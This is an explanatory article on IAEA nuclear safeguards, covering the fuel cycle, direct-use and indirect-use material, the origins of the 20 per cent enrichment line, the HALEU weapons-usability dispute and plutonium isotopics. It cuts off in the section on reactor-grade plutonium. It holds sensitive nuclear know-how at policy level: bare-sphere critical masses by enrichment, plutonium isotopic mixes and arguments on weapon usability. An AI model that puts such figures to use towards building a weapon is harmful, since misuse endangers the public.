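# Direct-use nuclear material, significant quantities and the sensitive stages of the fuel cycle

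## The nuclear fuel cycle and what safeguards are meant to detect

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep their civil nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA sorts uranium, plutonium and thorium by how much work it would take to turn the material into a nuclear explosive. For each kind, it sets how much missing material its inspectors should detect, and how quickly.

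Safeguards are needed because peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy share most of their materials and some of their plants. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) starts from this overlap. It is a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress until 1995. The reactions that give a bomb the force of many thousands of tons of high explosive also produce useful energy when controlled in a reactor.

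### Fission, isotopes, and fissile and fertile material

Every atom has a nucleus made of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, so every uranium atom has 92 and every plutonium atom has 94. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons. These variants are called isotopes and are named by their total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. The two behave almost identically in chemical reactions but very differently when a neutron strikes them.

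Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, usually after it absorbs a neutron. The split releases energy, two lighter and strongly radioactive fragments (the fission products) and, typically, two or three new neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. A reactor holds the average at one, so its output stays steady. In an explosive the average is above one, so the reaction grows.

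An isotope is fissile if neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists uranium-233, uranium-235, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241 as examples. Uranium-238 and plutonium-240 are fissionable but not fissile, because only sufficiently fast neutrons can split them.

A fertile isotope can capture a neutron and turn into nuclear explosive material. The main example is uranium-238, which becomes uranium-239 when it captures a neutron. Uranium-239 then turns into plutonium-239 through two beta decays, in each of which a neutron changes into a proton and emits an electron. Thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in the same way. Uranium-238 and thorium-232 are the only two fertile materials that occur in nature.

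Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which is fissile, and 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which is fertile. Material for a nuclear explosive can be made from it either by concentrating the uranium-235 or by putting the uranium-238 in a reactor and recovering the plutonium that forms.

### From the mine to spent fuel

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of facilities that uranium passes through before and after its use in a reactor. It starts at a mine, and a nearby mill concentrates the ore into a crude oxide called yellowcake. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment plants use as feed.

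An enrichment plant raises the proportion of uranium-235 and leaves a larger stream of depleted uranium, called tails. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to roughly 3 to 5 per cent. A fuel fabrication plant converts the enriched uranium hexafluoride into uranium dioxide, forms it into pellets, seals these in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies.

In the reactor, fission of uranium-235 supplies most of the heat at first. Uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons, so plutonium builds up in the fuel as the reactor runs, and part of it fissions in place. After a few years the operator removes the assemblies as spent fuel, which is still mostly uranium, with small shares of plutonium and fission products. Radiation from the fission products makes the fuel dangerous to approach and difficult to handle. The operator can store it pending disposal, or a reprocessing plant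 can separate the uranium and plutonium from the fission products. A fabrication plant can then mix the recovered plutonium with uranium to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel.

Few countries have every stage of the fuel cycle. Some reactors run on natural uranium and need no enrichment, and many states that operate reactors have never reprocessed their fuel.

The stages also differ in the form of the material that inspectors have to verify. Most reactors and fuel stores hold it as discrete items, such as fuel assemblies, which an inspector can count, identify and check for tampering. Conversion, enrichment, fabrication and reprocessing plants handle it in bulk, as gas, liquid, powder or thousands of small pellets. Inspectors there have to weigh, sample and analyse the material, and every measurement carries an error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators can often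 only estimate it. A shortfall of a few kilograms at a bulk plant is therefore harder to interpret than a missing assembly, because it may be theft, a measurement error or residue in the pipework.

### One agency, two tasks

In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), David Fischer traces the Agency to President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Agency's Statute and then worked there for over two decades, describes it as tied to a single technology that can serve "either as a weapon or as a practical and useful tool". Eighty-one nations approved the Statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957.

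Under Article II the Agency is to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Promotion and safeguards compete for money, and member states have often insisted that their budgets move together. OTA reported that the safeguards budget had essentially not grown in real terms since 1985, although the number of plants to inspect kept rising. OTA expected great resistance within the Agency to any increase for safeguards without a matching one for technical assistance.

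*IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983) gives the destructiveness of nuclear weapons as the first reason governments built a safeguards system for nuclear material and not for other dangerous substances. The second is that most nuclear materials, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria, are easy to detect and can be measured accurately. In the early years they were also scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries, so governments could follow their spread. The booklet is the Agency's account of its own work, and its claim about detection and measurement holds better for sealed fuel than for a large bulk plant. OTA doubted that conventional accounting could reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a large reprocessing plant.

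The first safeguards covered single transactions. In the 1950s exporting states, led by the United States, wrote inspection rights into their supply agreements, and in the early 1960s they began to hand inspections over to the IAEA. Its inspectors made their first visit under the new system in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The rules that followed, published as information circular INFCIRC/66, applied only to particular plants, shipments or supply agreements. A state could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and run another plant without them.

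France tested a weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and Fischer judged these piecemeal safeguards clearly inadequate to deter others. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, widened the scope of safeguards. Under the treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) are nuclear-weapon states. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. In return, the parties keep a right to civil nuclear energy.

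### The objective of a comprehensive agreement

Each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes its own comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and nearly all of these agreements follow INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under this model, safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. The full procedures start when uranium or thorium that is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They end when the IAEA determines that the material is used up, too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or practicably irrecoverable.

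Paragraph 28 sets out the objective of safeguards, which is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons or other explosive devices, "or for purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) points out that diversion here has its ordinary English meaning of turning something to a different use. Because the objective covers unknown purposes, inspectors who find material missing do not have to show that anybody is building a bomb with it.

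Safeguards are meant to detect diversion, and inspectors have no power to stop it. OTA stressed that a state could lawfully accumulate fissionable material in a civil programme under inspection and then withdraw from safeguards. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, after making an arrangement with the Agency.

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. Until then the IAEA had concentrated on declared material. Its glossary now lists three generic objectives for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Quantities and deadlines bear most directly on the first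 objective and help much less with a plant that nobody has reported. OTA thought that finding such plants probably mattered more than incrementally improving safeguards at declared ones.

Safeguards on declared material rely mainly on accountancy. The operator keeps books for each defined area of a plant, takes a physical inventory at intervals and reports any difference between the books and the inventory as material unaccounted for. The Agency then verifies the figures independently, which OTA compares to an auditor checking a bank's accounts. Cameras, seals and other containment measures supplement the books.

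An auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy matters, and on this point the model agreement is silent. Paragraphs 98 to 116 define nineteen terms, and neither "significant quantities" nor "timely detection" is among them. The omission is odd, because the drafters did commit themselves to numbers elsewhere. They defined an "effective kilogram", for instance, which weights material by its importance to safeguards. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the rule is

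effective kilograms = mass in kilograms × (enrichment)²

with enrichment as a fraction. A tonne of uranium at 4 per cent therefore counts as 1,000 × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90 per cent as 810. Natural uranium has a fixed factor of 0.0001, so ten tonnes of it make one effective kilogram.

Limits on how much inspection a plant has to accept are based on effective kilograms. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms, in stock or in yearly throughput, receives at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, other than reactors and sealed stores, the maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days a year, where E is the stock or throughput in effective kilograms. This maximum is never set below 450 inspector-days. At E = 400, it is 600. These rules limit inspection effort but do not specify how much missing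 material should cause alarm.

The objective cannot guide an inspection without that figure. According to OTA, the Agency must assume an amount whose loss it wants to detect, a period over which the loss might occur, and the statistical confidence it needs before raising the possibility of diversion. However small an amount the Agency chooses, a state could still take that much by removing it more slowly. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the task of defining the terms went to SAGSI, the Agency's standing advisory group on safeguards implementation. The resulting thresholds, which include 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, are thus the Agency's working figures and not part of the model text.

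### The three categories of nuclear material

INFCIRC/153 includes the idea of ranking material by its closeness to a weapon. Paragraph 6 directs the Agency to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle involving material from which explosives "could readily be made", and to keep verification of other material to a minimum. This is why enrichment and reprocessing receive special attention.

The IAEA glossary uses two tests to classify nuclear material by how readily it could be used in a nuclear explosive. Material is direct-use if it could go into an explosive without further enrichment or transmutation (the conversion of one isotope into another, as in a reactor). All other nuclear material is indirect-use. For uranium, the boundary is 20 per cent uranium-235. The second test divides direct-use material by whether it contains substantial amounts of fission products. Irradiated material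 does, and turning it into weapon components would take more time and effort than using unirradiated material.

The plutonium in a spent fuel assembly is direct-use material even though nobody could use it without first reprocessing the fuel, because reprocessing is a chemical separation that involves no transmutation or enrichment. Fresh power-reactor fuel is indirect-use material, although a worker can handle it with modest precautions.

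Plutonium containing 80 per cent or more plutonium-238 is not direct-use material. Neptunium and americium could in principle be used in an explosive, but the Statute does not list them as nuclear material, and the Agency has monitored separated stocks under a different arrangement since 1999.

| Category in the IAEA glossary | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated direct-use material | Needs no transmutation or further enrichment; no substantial fission products | Highly enriched uranium, separated plutonium, uranium-233, fresh MOX fuel |
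| Irradiated direct-use material | Needs no transmutation or further enrichment, but contains substantial fission products | Plutonium in spent reactor fuel, highly enriched uranium in irradiated research-reactor fuel |
| Indirect-use material | Needs enrichment or irradiation first | Natural uranium, depleted uranium, low enriched uranium in fresh power-reactor fuel, thorium |

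## Uranium: why the line is drawn at 20 per cent

Uranium with 19.75 per cent uranium-235 is classed as indirect-use material, and uranium with 20 per cent as direct-use. Uranium becomes steadily less suitable for an explosive as its enrichment falls because of the physics of the chain reaction, but the choice of 20 per cent as the boundary came from American export policy in the 1950s, not from physics.

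### Critical mass and dilution

The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction for a given shape, density and surroundings. A neutron released by fission may split another nucleus, be absorbed without causing fission, or escape through the surface. In a small piece of metal, most neutrons escape. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, fission releases just enough neutrons to replace those absorbed or lost through the surface.

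Published critical masses usually refer to a bare sphere, which is solid metal at normal density with nothing around it to reflect escaping neutrons. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives 48 kg for pure uranium-235.

Mixing in uranium-238 raises this figure. The uranium-235 nuclei become sparser, so a neutron travels further before it meets one, and the sphere has to be larger to keep the neutron inside. The uranium-238 also absorbs some neutrons and slows many others below the speed needed to split uranium-238. At enrichments of about 6 per cent and below, these losses are so large that no bare sphere can sustain the reaction, whatever its size.

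Ordinary power-reactor fuel works below that level only because the water around the fuel rods slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. A nuclear explosion depends on fast neutrons, so the same fuel cannot produce one.

Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, used a computer simulation of neutrons moving through the metal to calculate bare-sphere critical masses at a range of enrichments. The last column gives the mass of uranium-235 in each sphere, which is the critical mass multiplied by the enrichment.

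| Enrichment (per cent uranium-235) | Bare-sphere critical mass (kg of uranium) | Uranium-235 in that mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 53 | 50 |
| 70 | 87 | 61 |
| 45 | 185 | 83 |
| 30 | 367 | 110 |
| 19.75 | 782 | 154 |
| 15 | 1,351 | 203 |

As enrichment falls from 93 to 19.75 per cent, the critical mass rises nearly fifteenfold, while the amount of uranium-235 in it only triples. Glaser lists the bare critical mass at 10 per cent simply as very large.

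The critical masses in the series show no abrupt change at 20 per cent. Halving the enrichment multiplies the critical mass by a little over three in the upper part of the range and by nearly four below 20 per cent. Interpolation between Glaser's figures gives uranium at exactly 20 per cent a critical mass only about 2 per cent lower than that of uranium at 19.75 per cent. These critical masses are reference values for comparing materials, and the IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing them with its significant quantities.

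Enrichment affects neutron emission as well as critical mass. Uranium-238 spontaneously emits far more neutrons than uranium-235, and these make a nuclear explosive harder to build. Glaser concluded that low enriched uranium is plainly unsuitable for the crude devices an inexperienced group might attempt. Like critical mass, this drawback grows gradually as the share of uranium-238 increases.

### An export rule from 1954

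The 20 per cent figure goes back to Atoms for Peace, the programme that followed Eisenhower's speech of December 1953. The United States wanted to supply research reactors to other countries, partly so that its manufacturers would later win orders for power reactors. Soviet officials objected from the start. In May 1954 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the US Secretary of State that the spread of power reactors would increase the material available for weapons.

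In August 1954 the US National Security Council specified that fuel for the exported reactors should be "of less than weapons grade". Brown and Glaser recount in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* that the government had never officially determined what that meant. In a memorandum the same year, Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed an answer based on the principle that no foreign country should receive enough material for even one small nuclear explosive.

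Hafstad relied on information from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, which indicated that uranium enriched to 10 per cent was not suitable for any practical weapon. He therefore recommended treating uranium up to 10 per cent as safe in any amount. He considered uranium between 10 and 20 per cent to have no weapons significance provided that each country's total stayed under a cap that fell as enrichment rose. Even a country holding the full amount would, in his view, need "the utmost ingenuity" to make a weapon from it.

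Hafstad chose 20 per cent over the safer 10 per cent for the sake of reactor performance. Research reactors in the United States ran on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which the government did not intend to export. A reactor using 20 per cent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 per cent more uranium-235 than with 93 per cent fuel, and Hafstad expected no "large sacrifice in cost or usefulness". Brown and Glaser interpret the 20 per cent limit as a compromise between reactor performance and weapons risk, and the cap on quantity as a way to contain the remaining risk.

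The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very low-power reactors, and thought a first allocation of 100 kg of uranium-235 might fuel three to fifty of them. American firms instead sold several much larger reactors, and the core of just one could nearly reach the cap for a whole country. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 per cent limit and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. These exports reached almost 18 tons by 1978.

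Highly enriched research fuel was an obvious target for diversion. Glaser cites Iraq, which in 1991 planned a crash programme to take 80 per cent enriched fuel, then under safeguards, from a Soviet-supplied research reactor and enrich it further. The US government had already set up a programme in 1978 to develop low enriched fuels for research reactors, which brought back the 20 per cent limit. In 1980 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the IAEA, recommended 20 per cent or less for research reactors and described that level as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability".

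Hafstad considered 20 per cent acceptable only in limited amounts, but Brown and Glaser found that the later programme never adopted his limit. The IAEA classifies uranium below 20 per cent as indirect-use material whatever the amount. Brown and Glaser point out that this is not entirely consistent with the 1954 analysis.

US domestic rules followed a similar course, according to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), five American nuclear specialists writing in *Science*. The AEC organised a new study in the mid-1960s, and its security rules then exempted any quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. Its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same limit in a 1979 rule on physical protection.

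The reasons are still classified, so Kemp and colleagues can only suggest some. Uranium between 10 and 20 per cent was rare and used mainly in research reactors, each of which held too little for a weapon. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would steal from several reactors at once. The industry panel that shaped the AEC's thinking also expected a future of plutonium-fuelled reactors, which would have made this uranium seem a minor risk by comparison. But J. Carson Mark, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10 per cent.

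### Why the line has lasted

Enrichment is easy to measure. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so an inspector with a detector can estimate the enrichment of many items without opening them, and a laboratory can measure it much more precisely from a sample. Two laboratories testing the same sample should get nearly the same result, whatever they think of the state's intentions. A rule based on whether somebody could build a device from the material would instead depend on classified knowledge and guesses about the builder's skill.

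For decades the exact position of the line also made little practical difference, because the power industry used almost no uranium enriched to anywhere near 20 per cent. A boundary at 12 or 30 per cent would have classified the industry's fuel in the same way. The material affected by such a change was mostly in research reactors, in modest amounts. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's introduction to the subject, ordinary power-reactor fuel poses no proliferation threat mainly because its critical mass is impractically large.

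Research reactors provide a separate argument for a limit close to 20 per cent. Fuel of lower enrichment contains more uranium-238, so more plutonium builds up in it during use. Very low enrichment therefore makes the fresh fuel unattractive for weapons but the spent fuel more attractive, and high enrichment does the reverse. Glaser modelled a typical 30-megawatt research reactor at enrichments from slightly enriched to weapon-grade and estimated the uranium it would need and the plutonium it would produce. The results confirmed that a limit just under 20 per cent is useful, and Glaser used them to argue against proposals for new research reactors running on 20 to 50 per cent fuel. This conclusion applies to research reactors and does not settle what the limit should be for a power reactor with a core many times larger.

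The 20 per cent line has also become politically important. It featured prominently in the arguments over Iran's nuclear programme, where 20 per cent counted as a step towards weapon grade because reaching it already takes most of the separative work, or enrichment effort, required. The Nuclear Security Summits that began in 2010 sought to minimise civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium, and when Brown and Glaser wrote, governments planned to end its civilian use by 2035. These efforts rely on everyone drawing the line in the same place, so moving it would mean reopening agreements and rules that have nothing to do with reactor fuel.

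### The dispute over HALEU

High-assay low enriched uranium (HALEU) is the upper part of the low enriched range, roughly 5 to 20 per cent, although most participants in the dispute use the term for 10 to 20 per cent. Reactor developers want it because many new designs cannot run on ordinary fuel. Very small reactors use their neutrons so inefficiently that they cannot start without HALEU. Most designers favour 19.75 per cent, which leaves a small margin below the 20 per cent limit.

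This fills the gap that used to make the exact position of the line unimportant. According to Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, the new designs need hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also co-wrote the *Science* article with R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Mark Deinert of the Colorado School of Mines, Frank von Hippel of Princeton and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the design of the hydrogen bomb.

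Kemp and colleagues argue that the practical limit for weapons is well below 20 per cent, and estimate it at about 12 per cent. Small stocks of HALEU were tolerable because nobody had enough in one place for a weapon. But the US government was funding more than ten reactor concepts with cores containing from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. If the estimate is right, a single core could hold enough for a weapon, and a state with fresh fuel on site would not need to enrich anything. Kemp and colleagues write that such a state would be "only days away from a bomb", presumably assuming it had already made every other preparation.

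The estimate comes from a well-known formula and open data on critical masses. Some of the formula's constants derive from classified weapons tests, so Kemp and colleagues had to approximate them from unclassified systems. They concede that such a device would be large and that stray neutrons from uranium-238 could weaken the explosion, but they see no convincing reason why it could not be built. Although this falls short of a demonstration, the estimate agrees fairly well with the 10 per cent that Los Alamos gave the AEC in 1954 and that Mark gave Congress thirty years later. Both of those judgements came from people with access to the classified data.

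Their main recommendations were a new assessment by weapons-laboratory experts, followed by independent review, because the Department of Energy (DOE) had a conflict of interest from its heavy spending on HALEU, and a limit on power-reactor fuel of less than 10 to 12 per cent enrichment, which they thought many designs could accept at modest cost. Where developers kept higher enrichments, amounts large enough to matter should receive the strictest level of physical protection, Category I, which requires operators to prevent theft. Under US and international standards, HALEU now reaches Category II at most, which aims to detect theft early.

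Stricter guarding would help against thieves and terrorists, but it would do little to stop a government from using its own fuel for weapons. The lower enrichment limit matters more in that case.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied that September in an open letter to the editor of *Science*. It said Kemp and colleagues had neglected the technical difficulty of turning HALEU into a weapon, a task it called highly complex and, for some advanced reactor fuels, "even impossible". The society also accused them of prescribing the result of the review they were asking for.

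The last objection is fair. Kemp and colleagues say that a key outcome of the study should be a lower limit, which is odd to ask of an open inquiry. The point about fuel types is also reasonable, because some fuels would be much harder than others to turn back into metal. But that difficulty protects best against a thief. It would be a smaller obstacle for a state that had built up the industry to make or process its own fuel.

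Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the argument unconvincing in several respects. Their main policy point is that the maximum enrichment should be set by weighing risks and benefits, so that it allows useful peaceful applications and keeps the proliferation risk acceptable. They consider the drawbacks of a lower limit for nuclear technology "real and meaningful". Kemp and colleagues reason in the same way, presenting 10 to 12 per cent as a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, but the two groups disagree about how large those risks and benefits are. The drawbacks for reactor designers can be debated in public, but much of the evidence on weapons is secret.

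Lyman returned to the history in November 2025, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article about a recently declassified document that is nearly fifty years old. The document contains the NRC's comments on a State Department cable about IAEA safeguards and uranium with a high fissile content, according to the newsletter reposted in Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, November 10, 2025* (2025). Lyman presented it as a missing piece in the "murky origins" of the IAEA's system and as grounds for an international review of small reactors that need HALEU, according to the summary in Salisbury CND's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025).

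According to an article quoted in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025), the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already classed uranium enriched to below 20 per cent as indirect-use material and gave its significant quantity as 75 kg of contained uranium-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium. Moore called the article excellent but disputed its explanation of what a significant quantity means.

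A document of that age can help show what officials knew when the IAEA was developing its categories. But only people with current weapons knowledge and the right clearances can say with much confidence whether a modern state could use HALEU in a weapon.

### Official reviews and policy by October 2026

Some official bodies had raised the issue before the *Science* article appeared. In 2023 the NRC stated that HALEU might require supplemental security measures because of the current threat environment and a changing understanding of the risks. The same year, a National Academies study of advanced reactors recommended reassessing HALEU's proliferation and security risks. Kemp and colleagues cite that study in calling for a review, while the American Nuclear Society holds that it contradicts their proposal for the United States to redefine HALEU on its own. The two readings are compatible because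 the study could support a review without supporting a lower limit.

The main official reply came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the DOE responsible for the American weapons stockpile and non-proliferation. On 2 January 2025 its administrator, Jill Hruby, responded to the article in a letter posted by *Science*, which NNSA (2025) republished a few days later. She announced that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a National Academies report on the proliferation risks of HALEU fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an expert group that von Hippel co-founded, recorded the announcement in *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

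Hruby listed reactor type, enrichment level, fuel quantity and fuel form as important factors in the risk. Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reported that she favoured "risk-informed and adaptive approaches". Only one of her four factors is enrichment, which suggests that she did not think a single percentage was enough to judge the risk. Hafstad had similarly paired enrichment with quantity.

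The National Academies do not appear to have published such a report by early October 2026, and it is unclear whether the NNSA commissioned it. The IAEA's categories still use the 20 per cent line, while the US government is working to increase the supply of HALEU. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reports that the DOE made its third round of conditional commitments in July 2026, covering a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and a microreactor that Radiant Industries plans to deploy for the US Air Force.

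The NNSA itself supplies HALEU. *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the newsletter of the agency's non-proliferation office, describes how the office blends surplus highly enriched uranium down to HALEU for industry and helps companies build safeguards, security and proliferation resistance into their designs. Blending down has a real non-proliferation benefit because it removes material far more dangerous than the product. But the agency that would commission the review now has a stake in the fuel's success, which supports the case Kemp and colleagues made for outside reviewers.

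Commercial supply of HALEU remains small. When the DOE announced $2.7 billion in enrichment grants in January 2026, Centrus Energy had shown that it could produce HALEU at pilot scale in Ohio, but the government had still not bought fuel for a reserve. Stein, writing that month in *Why Billions for Uranium Enrichment Still Won't Deliver Nuclear Fuel*, doubted that companies would build plants to produce HALEU in bulk without a committed buyer. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the DOE had not documented any analysis of whether its measures were enough to expand commercial production.

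The delay leaves some time to change the rules before much of the industry depends on 19.75 per cent fuel. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2024 that the matter was urgent because companies need to know the security risks before they fix their designs. Every reactor that goes ahead with HALEU in the meantime makes a limit of 10 or 12 per cent more expensive to adopt.

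## Plutonium: why separation matters more than isotopic grade

The IAEA classifies uranium by its isotopes, with a boundary at 20 per cent uranium-235, but makes almost no such distinction for plutonium. A kilogram from a dismantled warhead and a kilogram from old power-reactor fuel belong to the same category, although any weapons laboratory would prefer the first. Inspectors' treatment of plutonium depends mainly on whether it is still mixed with fission products.

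### How the isotopic mix changes

Some of the plutonium-239 that forms from uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs another neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240. Further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. A little plutonium-238 also forms, through a longer chain that includes neptunium. The share of these other isotopes grows as the fuel stays in the reactor. Engineers measure that exposure as burn-up, the energy the fuel has released in gigawatt-days per tonne.

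*Plutonium Isotopics*, a 1997 paper by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, lists typical figures for spent fuel from power reactors.

| Reactor type | Burn-up (GWd/t) | Pu-239 (%) | Pu-240 (%) | Pu-241 (%) | Pu-242 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early gas-cooled | 3.6 | 77.9 | 18.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Heavy-water | 7.5 | 66.4 | 26.9 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Advanced gas-cooled | 18.0 | 53.7 | 30.8 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
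| Soviet graphite-moderated (RBMK) | 20.0 | 50.2 | 33.7 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Boiling-water | 27.5 | 59.8 | 23.7 | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Pressurised-water | 33.0 | 56.0 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 5.4 |

The isotopic mix depends on the type of reactor as well as on burn-up. RBMK fuel contains more plutonium-240 than pressurised-water fuel, although it has released much less energy, because the two reactors differ in their fuel and in how they slow neutrons. The figures are averages, and some parts of a fuel rod hold plutonium with a smaller share of heavy isotopes than the rest. The mix keeps changing after the fuel leaves the reactor, as plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years.

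The US Department of Energy grades plutonium by its plutonium-240 content, regardless of its origin. Weapon-grade plutonium has no more than 7 per cent, reactor-grade has 19 per cent or more, and fuel-grade is in between. Although the early gas-cooled reactors in the table were power reactors, their plutonium, at 18.1 per cent, is just below reactor-grade.

A power station can even produce near-weapon-grade plutonium by accident. In the early 1970s leaking fuel rods forced the operator of the Dresden-2 reactor in Illinois to unload its whole first core early. The core contained a few hundred kilograms of plutonium with 89 to 95 per cent plutonium-239.

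### One rule, with one exemption

The IAEA's system does not use any of these grades. It sorts nuclear material by element and, for uranium alone, by enrichment. All plutonium is direct-use material unless 80 per cent or more of it is plutonium-238. The model safeguards agreement also lets a state ask the IAEA to exempt such plutonium from safeguards.

Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, compared with about 24,000 for plutonium-239, and its rapid decay produces a lot of heat. Even a few grams can melt if the heat cannot escape. This heat makes nearly pure plutonium-238 useful for powering spacecraft but impractical for explosives.

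The exemption covers very little plutonium. In the pressurised-water fuel above, the four listed isotopes make up 98.3 per cent of the plutonium, so plutonium-238 can account for at most 1.7 per cent. Plutonium above the 80 per cent plutonium-238 threshold does not occur in ordinary spent fuel and has to be made deliberately, for its heat.

According to the Australian paper, the single rule exists because fast neutrons can split every isotope of plutonium. Plutonium-240 does not dilute plutonium-239 the way uranium-238 dilutes uranium-235. The IAEA therefore has no threshold, like the 20 per cent line for uranium enrichment, between fresh weapon-grade plutonium and the plutonium in a spent fuel assembly.

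### The hope of denaturing

In 1946 some of the people best placed to know thought such a line might exist. A board of consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, had prepared a plan for international control of atomic energy at the US State Department's request. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency should own every dangerous activity, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production. Nations and private companies could run the rest.

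The plan relied partly on "denaturing", adding an isotope that spoils a material for weapons but leaves it usable in a reactor. The consultants believed that both uranium-235 and plutonium could be denatured. Chemistry cannot remove the added isotope because it is the same element, so restoring the material would require an isotope separation plant.

The consultants expected denatured fuel to make large power reactors safe enough for national ownership under modest supervision. They thought a government that seized the material from one might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor that produced its fuel. About half of the future power industry could therefore be open to competition, and the other half would belong to the agency.

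They claimed only that denatured material would be unusable "by any methods we now know" and that finding better methods would take a very large effort. They conceded that such developments did "not appear to be in principle impossible" and warned that the line between safe and dangerous activities would not stay fixed.

The public took denaturing for a more complete solution than that. The State Department had published the plan on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had called together twelve of its leading scientists and engineers to clarify the point, including Hans Bethe, Oppenheimer and Glenn Seaborg, the co-discoverer of plutonium. In a statement that accompanies the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they explained that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent weapons, but would only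 make them much less effective. Building separation plants to undo it might take one to three years, but it would be unwise to count on a delay of even one year unless the world could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. They concluded that denaturing "cannot of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

For secrecy, they did not say which materials denaturing protected well and which badly. Later policy made the distinction clear. The 20 per cent limit on exported reactor fuel applies the idea to uranium, with uranium-238 as the denaturant. No government or agency has adopted a comparable limit for plutonium, apart from the exemption for nearly pure plutonium-238.

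### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

The US government has held since the 1970s that plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons. Its best-known evidence is a 1962 underground test in Nevada, which it declassified in July 1977. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released more information on 27 June 1994, as part of a wider disclosure covered in Chemical and Engineering News' *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*.

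According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the test succeeded, its yield was below 20 kilotons, and the plutonium came from the United Kingdom under a 1958 defence agreement. The department would not disclose the isotopic composition because doing so might help a country seeking weapons.

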